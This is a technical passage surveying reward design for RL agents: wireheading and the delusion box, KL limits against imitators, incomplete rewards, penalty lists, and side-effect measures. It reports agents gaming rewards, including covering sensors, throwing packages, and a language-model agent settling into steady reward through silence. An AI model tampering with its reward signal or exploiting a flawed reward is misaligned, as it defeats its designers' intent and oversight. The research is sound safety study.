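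An engineer doesn't need a theory that explains all behaviour, only a machine that leaves the room. But the worry about explaining too much has a practical counterpart. For almost any reward $R(s)$, a designer can choose the density

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{R(s)}}{Z}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log p(s) = R(s) - \log Z,$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant doesn't affect the choice between plans of equal length. A density that the designer can choose freely can therefore reproduce any such reward, including a bad one. Familiarity offers separate protection only to the extent that the density comes from data.

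One of Berseth and colleagues' experiments bears on the argument about long periods. Enemies chase the agent through a house where the doors are in different places each time. The agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first to reach a room that the enemies can't enter. It learned this only when it also received a bonus for visiting new places. Looking further ahead led the agent to a better dark room, since the safe room is also the quietest place on the map.

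### Controlling the sensors

An agent can also make its observations familiar by changing what its sensors report. If the fitted density is accurate, the second term of SMiRL's reward averages 1/2 for each number, so the average reward per number is $-\log\sigma_i - \tfrac12$. Making a reading ten times steadier reduces $\sigma_i$ to a tenth and adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the reward at every step, whatever happens in the environment. In Doom, Berseth and colleagues reduced each image to 20 numbers before fitting the density, so making all of them ten times steadier would add about 46 per step. With a normal density, the reward grows without limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero.

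By comparison, a single reading three standard deviations from the mean lowers the reward by 4.5. Two steps with one steadier sensor would make up for that, so an agent could take an unusual action, such as covering its camera, without losing reward overall if the readings were steady afterwards.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out the argument for an agent that seeks reward. Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and $r$ its average reward without the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

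$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, that happens when $P$ exceeds 0.83, and exploration can bring $P$ close to 1 if the box is there. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions also uses the box, because the observations the box produces are easier to predict.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes tampering with the reward signal, known as wireheading, from exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. A better reward can fix the second problem, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

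Fixing the density before the agent starts removes most of the incentive. Since $\sigma_i$ can no longer shrink, the agent gains only 1/2 per number on average from a perfectly steady reading at the mean, or 10 per step in the Doom example instead of 46. But it could still get this gain by holding a picture of an average scene in front of its camera.

Another remedy is to define the reward on the state of the modelled environment instead of on the observations, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes. Covering the camera then earns no reward, because the agent's model still contains the room. This requires an accurate model. The page argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail in simpler ways first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That argument offers little reassurance about a planner whose search tends to pick out the model's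 errors. DINO-WM and LeWM also compute their latent states from camera images, so covering the camera changes the latent state too.

### Tasks that require something new

A robot has to make unfamiliar observations to tidy a room it has never seen, so designers usually add the familiarity reward to the task reward with a small weight $\alpha$. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, the best weight was about 0.12, and the system then reached its final reward in roughly half as many steps as it did without the familiarity reward. A weight of 0.01 made no clear difference, and weights of 0.25 or more led to a worse final result than using no familiarity reward.

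A single weight $\alpha$ on surprise can't separate useful novelty from harmful novelty. Suppose two plans each earn 10 for the task and pass through states with a total surprise of 6. One goes down a new corridor, and the other knocks over an expensive object. Both score $10 - 6\alpha$, so any weight that rules out the second plan also rules out the first.

Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-adaptive agent instead chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise. Before each episode, it picks one of the two rewards with a standard method for choosing between slot machines, which favours the option that has worked better but keeps trying the other. After episode $m$, it measures success as

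$$f_m = \left|\frac{H_m - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|,$$

where $H_m$ is the entropy of the states in the episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the average for a random agent. The idea is that an agent in control of its environment can make the entropy very different from what random actions produce, in either direction. Two earlier methods, from 2021 and 2022, also combined the two rewards but switched between them at fixed intervals.

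The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it reached the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived. In a simplified version of Freeway, it did about as well as an agent trained on the score. But controlling entropy isn't always useful. In simplified Space Invaders, the agent trained on the score and the random agent produced about the same entropy, so entropy is a weak indicator of good play there.

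The method can even choose the wrong direction. In another test, the agent had to catch butterflies that flew at random. When there were few butterflies, catching them reduced the entropy a great deal, and the adaptive agent caught almost all of them. When there were very many, a random agent already caught a large number, so the adaptive agent avoided them to differ from it as much as possible, and scored poorly.

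### Staying close to human behaviour

A designer can require familiar actions instead of rewarding familiar observations. The system learns to predict what a trusted person would do, and the agent maximises its reward while staying close to those predictions. Covering the camera would count against the agent if people rarely do it, however steady the image is.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and an imitation policy $\beta$, it is

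$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where each $a$ is a whole sequence of actions. If the agent always carries out a sequence to which the imitator gives probability $q$, the divergence is $\ln(1/q)$, measured in nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats allows one in 485 million. Behaviour with zero probability has an infinite cost.

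Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that limiting an agent's divergence from an imitation of a person fails in novel situations, because the agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the person. Suppose that someone never presses a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 5%. An agent that presses it 5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Training makes the imitator likely to predict what the person does, but does not force it to rule out everything the person would never do.

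Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every policy a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose that the robot sees snow for the first time. The imitator's hypotheses include one in which the person goes on behaving as before, and another in which the person behaves normally until it snows and then does whatever earns the most reward. Recordings without snow fit both equally well. The second hypothesis needs a longer program, which reduces its weight by a factor of at most $2^{\Delta}$, where

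$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d .$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes an object. The $K$ terms are for the reward $U$, the new event $E$, and the product of the target score $v$ and the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code that searches for a good policy. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ in its prediction, so the KL divergence of that behaviour from the imitator is at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats. If $\Delta$ were 30, the total divergence would be at most about 21 nats, however long the agent continued.

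More training data barely helps. It affects the bound mainly through $K(E)$, because a larger dataset contains more of the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting the total variation distance, another common measure, is worse still. A policy optimised under that limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

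The theorem is a problem only if getting nearly the maximum reward is bad, as it can be when the reward omits something important. The ideal imitator can't run on any real computer, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The reward was a second model's score of how positive each student reply sounded. Over each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

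With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, so the agent receives a steady reward while both sides stay silent. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the teacher played by unmodified Mixtral to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

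Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real human behaviour than its budget was supposed to allow. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty responses were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is small.

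The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into a simple pattern. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, because silence is simple for other reasons. It also does not involve a new event like the one in the theorem.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

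For example, suppose two hypotheses remain. In a familiar situation, one gives turning left a probability of 0.7 and turning right 0.3, while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, 0.6 for left and 0.3 for right, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. In a new situation, one hypothesis might give left 0.9 and right 0.1, while the other gives left 0.1 and right 0.9. The imitator then uses 0.1 for each action and asks for help with probability 0.8.

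If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore limits its divergence from the person, and the agent can never take an action to which the person gives zero probability. The true description stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its initial weight, multiplied by $\delta$, is above the threshold for keeping hypotheses. Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite even over unlimited time.

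The method has drawbacks even in theory. Someone has to be available to answer the requests, and an agent tied to human behaviour may miss solutions that people would never try. The method also can't be computed exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest approximating the set with an ensemble, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. If every network mistakenly gives a harmful action a substantial probability, the lowest of those probabilities is still substantial.

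## Why a list of forbidden behaviours stays incomplete

Listing harmful outcomes and subtracting a penalty for each is a more direct way to rule out harmful plans than staying close to human behaviour. The planner then avoids the listed outcomes, but it will sacrifice anything else for even a tiny gain in reward. This happens even if the dynamics model and the value function are exact.

### Three goods and a reward that counts two

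Suppose a planner divides 12 units of a resource among three goods, in amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$. The true utility is $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The reward leaves out the third good and is only $\ln a + \ln b$.

| Division | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 3.22 | 3.91 |
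| (6, 6, 0.01), rounded | 3.58 | −1.02 |

From the first row to the second, reward and utility rise together, so a designer who tested only a weak search would think the reward worked. After that, utility falls while the reward keeps rising. The utility lost per unit of reward gained is greatest at the end, where cutting the third good from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.0015 to the reward but lowers utility by 2.3.

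Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They assume the following:

- A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute, so lowering one attribute makes room to raise another.
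- The reward never changes. It increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The robot keeps improving the reward until it approaches the highest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward ignores ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

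The minimum may be harmless, so a second theorem gives the condition for a large loss. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, however low, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to any chosen $u$ or below, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The example meets this condition if we measure each good by its logarithm.

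Without these assumptions, the loss may be small or absent:

- If the goods were perfect substitutes, with utility $a+b+c$, every division of the 12 units would be worth 12 and neglecting the third good would cost nothing.
- If the third good could not fall below 1, the search would end at (5.5, 5.5, 1), which is still worth 3.41.
- If the third good had its own separate supply, the planner would gain nothing by cutting it.
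- If the robot had to leave the third good alone, every gain in reward would be a real gain. Moving from (3, 7, 2) to (5, 5, 2) raises the reward from 3.04 to 3.22 and the utility from 3.74 to 3.91. Impact penalties try to achieve this for attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult.

A person could also replace the reward from time to time. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain before the person reacts. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. But suppose the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates. The person can then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, defined as

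$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resource. In the example, a good's sensitivity is one divided by its amount. At (2, 2, 8), the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125, so rewarding the first two goods is right for now. At (4, 4, 4) all three are equal, and the person has to stop the robot or change the reward. A planner with a fixed reward simply continues.

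A reward that counted every attribute would also solve the problem, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that rewards, like contracts, are unavoidably incomplete. People can fill the gaps in a contract using the laws and shared expectations around it, but a planner has only the written reward.

### Adding penalties one at a time

Designers often add a penalty after they see something go wrong. Suppose a robot is rewarded for delivering a package quickly. Throwing the package scores 10, kicking it 9.6, shoving it along with the torso 9.3, and carrying it carefully 7. A penalty of 5 for throwing makes kicking the best plan, and adding a penalty for kicking makes shoving the best. The robot carries the package only when the list of penalties covers every bad plan that scores above 7, and the designer doesn't know how many there are.

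The more candidate plans a planner searches, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the list omits. Suppose one in 10,000 random candidates is a harmful plan that no penalty covers and that outscores every acceptable plan. A round of 300 candidates has about a 3% chance of containing such a plan, but 9,000 random candidates have a 59% chance. CEM may find one sooner, because its later rounds sample near high-scoring candidates.

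Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described this pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the website Arbital. Whatever made a banned plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too. If a system that maximises human happiness is forbidden to administer heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick with much the same effect. Similarly, a company may respond to a new law banning a profitable practice by switching to the closest legal one.

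A ban can seem more complete than it is because one word may cover a very complicated set of things. "Poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules that has no simple chemical description. If a designer bans ten poisons, the planner can still use the others.

Yudkowsky expects the problem when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to check all the alternatives, and the system has no complete definition of what is valuable. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* responds that a system could learn from the patches it receives. Inverse reward design similarly treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. A planner that optimises its reward as written can do neither.

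### Harms that arise only in combination

Some things are harmless alone but dangerous together. Bleach and an acidic cleaner are both useful in a bathroom, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. A reward that adds up separate penalties can't penalise only the combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the robot uses each product and 0 otherwise. If neither product should be penalised alone, both weights in $-w_1x_1 - w_2x_2$ must be zero, so using both carries no penalty either. The reward needs another term, $-w_{12}\,x_1x_2$.

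With 30 features there are $30 \times 29/2 = 435$ pairs, 4,060 triples, and more than a billion combinations in all. Most are harmless, but someone has to work out which ones are not.

A single penalty on an outcome can replace many penalties on specific behaviours. For example, a penalty for toxic gas in the room covers every mixture that produces it, including those the designer doesn't know about. But the planner must then predict the gas, so its dynamics model must have learned what happens when the products mix. If the training recordings contain no such accident, the model may predict that the air will stay clean.

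### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined expert-written rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. They applied eight checks.

| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring results? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 publications |
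| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
| Do trained systems exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one car kept to the centre of the track when another line was better |
| Does it omit something important? | Without a term for comfort, harsh acceleration costs nothing |
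| Does it count something twice? | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 publications |

A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. For example, one reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

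The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The third asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let $p$ be the probability of a successful trip at which the two options are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −90. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 0.9$, or one crash for every nine successful trips. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To move this break-even point to one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be about 100,000.

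Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine rewards. The designers probably didn't forget collisions, since these are the most obvious harm in driving, but the collision penalties were too small compared with the other terms.

A small crash penalty is useful because a learner that crashes often may respond to a large one by staying still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Their findings concern research systems from 2021 or earlier, including one for a racing game, and don't show how safe today's commercial cars are.

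### Experts with four numbers to choose

Knox and colleagues inferred faults from published rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts write rewards for a task so small that a designer could hardly overlook anything. An agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

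The 30 participants had all studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and more than half were PhD students. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward for every placement of the food and water. Of these rewards, 53% failed to encode the task in at least one placement. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

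Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was in itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent stays hungry but collects 0.3 on most steps, and it avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food.

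Rewards that suited one learner often failed with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with different settings of a simple learning algorithm. The rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements, 15 had rejected a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. If the same is true of planners, a reward tuned with a short search may fail with a longer one.

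This was a single small task with a tight time limit, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the four numbers covered everything the task required, so a missing term can't explain the invalid rewards, and a complete list can still fail if its weights are wrong.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners faced a similar problem when they had to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match the preferences of an expert, who had compared pairs of video clips. Five saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. Without ties, this score is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs, so 12 correct out of 15 gives 0.6.

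Policies trained on participants' final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time when participants worked without the score and 63% when they had it. The groups were tiny and the results varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant. Participants changed the weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it. An earlier paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), used the same score in the food-and-water task and found that it helped practitioners choose between finished rewards.

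### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward code, read the training results and revise the code. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), rewards written by Eureka, an early system of this kind, beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

However, a high success rate can hide bad behaviour. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared human-written rewards with rewards from two systems that used the language model GPT-5. Eureka received only numerical results, while their own Reward Design Agent (RDA) also received videos of the robot. Another model, GPT-4.1, then used video to score how well each robot followed its instructions, from 0 to 1.

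| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks | 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.70 |

In one task, a humanoid robot was told to push a package gently to its destination, but with Eureka's reward it threw the package. In one RDA run, the robot leaned its torso against the package. The package always reached its destination, but the run scored only 0.30 for following instructions. RDA then changed the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package, and further revisions raised the score to 0.68. Repeated patching can therefore work well when something inspects the behaviour after each patch. Human-written rewards scored low on the humanoid tasks partly because only 8% of the robots' attempts succeeded.

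*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found similar problems in six published methods and two new ones. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was partly at fault, because simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place also scored well. In another task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

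Some machine-written rewards fail even at the stated task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write rewards for gridworld tasks. Common faults included errors about the program's interface and bonuses that the agent could collect repeatedly without finishing the task. On a task that required crossing a gap in lava, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with the plain task reward and 38% with the model's first attempt. An agent trained on a machine-written reward can also exploit its simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a walking reward that Eureka developed only in simulation, with no safety instruction and no variation in the simulated physics, left a real four-legged robot standing still.

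### When a short list is enough

A list works if it covers every bad plan that scores above the best acceptable one. In a narrow task, there may be few such plans. The tabletop results fit this, since even Eureka's rewards scored 0.87 there without anyone watching the robot. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, human judgements of whether the robot had succeeded correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score, compared with 0.26 on the humanoid tasks.

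Adding more terms can also do harm, because extra terms are harder to tune, can conflict with each other and may obscure the main goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore recommends deciding what counts as success and then choosing only the attributes needed to judge it. This is good advice for a system that does one job in known conditions, but it assumes that the designer can tell which attributes are necessary.

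Yudkowsky's conditions allow exceptions. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the central square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so a program doesn't need a list of bad positions.

Limiting the actions can make a larger task small enough to check. A machine that chooses among three approved actions for five steps has only 243 possible plans, all of which a person could review. With ten actions and ten steps, there are ten billion. Yudkowsky recommends approving strategies in advance instead of banning bad ones, so that anything the designer didn't think of stays forbidden. However, this also prevents the system from using good strategies that nobody approved.

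A hard constraint rules out a plan however well it scores, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. In the example with three goods, requiring at least 3 units of the third good moves the planner's choice to (4.5, 4.5, 3). That allocation has a utility of 4.11, close to the best possible 4.16, even though the reward still ignores the third good. A rough limit can therefore prevent most of the damage, but only if the designer knows that the third good matters.

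The planner's choice also lies exactly on the limit, so a prediction error can take the real outcome past it, as happened with the pressure in Boney and colleagues' simulated reactor. A safety margin helps if the errors are small.

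## Rewards that limit harm without listing it

Inverse reward design and side-effect penalties are meant to protect things that nobody thought to list. Inverse reward design makes the planner cautious in situations where nobody tested the reward. A side-effect penalty lowers the score of plans that change what the robot could do afterwards.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a reward in a few situations and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The reward is then good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but poor evidence of what the designer wants in other situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) expresses this idea as a formula.

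In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features. A trajectory $\xi$ has feature counts $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass tiles it crosses, and earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really wants, $\tilde w$ the written weights, and $\tilde M$ the training environment, which contains the situations the designer considered. A robot that follows the written reward there produces average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

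$$P(\tilde w \,|\, w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $w$ is the true reward:

$$P(w^* = w \,|\, \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

A candidate reward becomes more probable if it favours the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so assigning high values to all behaviour does not make a candidate more probable.

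For example, suppose the designer can write one of two rewards. A reward that penalises grass makes the robot take 10 steps over dirt, and one that ignores grass makes it take 6 steps, 4 of them over grass. Each step lowers the true reward by 1, and each grass tile lowers it by a further 2 or 0, with equal prior probability. If the further reduction is 2, the dirt path is worth −10 and the grass path −14, so with $\beta = 1$ the designer writes the grass penalty with probability $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$. If it is 0, the dirt path is worth −10 and the grass path −6, and the probability is about 0.02. A written grass penalty therefore raises the probability that grass matters from 50% to 98%.

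Neither path contains lava, so the true value of a lava tile has no effect on these probabilities. The written reward gives lava a weight of zero, but the formula leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

Calculating $\tilde Z$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a random sample of rewards or treat the behaviour $\tilde\phi$ as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert and apply a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations.

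### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't make a planner cautious by itself. The average of many linear rewards is another linear reward, and a planner that maximises it ignores how much the candidates disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of candidates $w_i$ from the formula above and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

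$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose a new map offers a 6-step shortcut across one lava tile and a 10-step way round. Each step is worth −1, and the candidate reward functions value the lava tile at −20, 0 and 20. On average the shortcut is worth −6 and the way round −10, so a planner that averages over the candidates takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut is worth −26, so a planner that assumes the worst case goes round. It would go round even if the tile were a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such tiles.

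*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with a reward inferred from demonstrations. Planning with the average reward gave a value of 8.0 for crossing an unknown tile and 5.2 for going round. Subtracting two standard deviations reduced the value of crossing to 2.7, so the robot went round.

The planner can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. If one candidate reward values lava at −10 and ice at 10, and another does the reverse, a path across one tile of each scores 0 under both, but taking the minimum at each step gives −20. The stepwise version worked much better in preliminary tests, probably because a small sample may not contain a candidate that assigns a low value to every kind of tile. It is also an ordinary fixed reward, $\min_i w_i^\top\phi(s)$, which any of the planners discussed so far could use.

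Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose two candidate rewards score plan A at 3 and 9, and plan B at 5 and 4. B has the better worst case. But if scores are measured relative to plan A, A scores 0 under both candidates and B scores 2 and −5, so A has the better worst case. With the starting state as the reference, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average feature counts from training, perhaps because their test maps resembled the training map.

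### Results in Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid of dirt, grass and target tiles. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava. In the simplest version, every terrain, including lava, had its own feature. A robot that literally followed the written reward often drove through the lava, while the cautious planner reliably avoided it.

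In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every tile in training, but one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious planner went to a tile that both sensors classified as a target.

The hardest versions had no feature for lava, and each tile instead produced 50 numbers. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, the cautious planner still mostly avoided lava. All methods did much worse when the designer instead trained a classifier to label each tile as dirt, grass or target. The classifier forces lava into one of these familiar categories before the planner evaluates it, so at least one lava tile is likely to look like a target. Planners that use a frozen classifier as their reward could have the same problem.

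The method also needs a candidate close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each tile, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wants. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes instead that the true reward has at least a known correlation with the written one, so the designer has to know the correlation rather than the features. It trains a policy against the worst such reward, and reports higher and steadier rewards than an earlier method over a wide range of correlations.

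### Penalising lost options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct in the training environment. If the robot already broke a vase there, the method would count the breakage as evidence of what the designer wanted. A lower $\beta$ allows for such mistakes, but also makes the robot less certain about everything the designer got right. The objection is serious because more than half the experts in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water task submitted a reward that failed in some layout.

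Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty $\lambda\, d(s; s')$ from the task reward. Here $s$ is the state the robot has caused, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, and $d$ measures the difference. They measure it by what the robot can still reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get there. It is 1 if the robot is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never reach it. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states $y$ in the set $S$:

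$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

In one of their gridworlds, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50, and each move costs 1. Suppose the short route takes 5 moves and pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, while the long route takes 7 moves and pushes the box sideways. Of 20 possible arrangements of robot and box, the corner push makes 15 unreachable and the sideways push makes 5 unreachable. If we ignore travel time, $d_{RR}$ is the fraction made unreachable, which is 0.75 for the short route and 0.25 for the long one. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$, the short route scores $50-5-7.5 = 37.5$ and the long one scores $50-7-2.5 = 40.5$, so the robot takes the long route.

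A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state. It fails here because even the sideways push is irreversible. The robot can push the box back, but then stands on the wrong side of it. Both routes receive the full penalty, so the robot takes the short one. In the experiments, the simpler penalty scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while relative reachability scored close to 1.

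*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the robot could earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ the action of doing nothing. The robot then maximises

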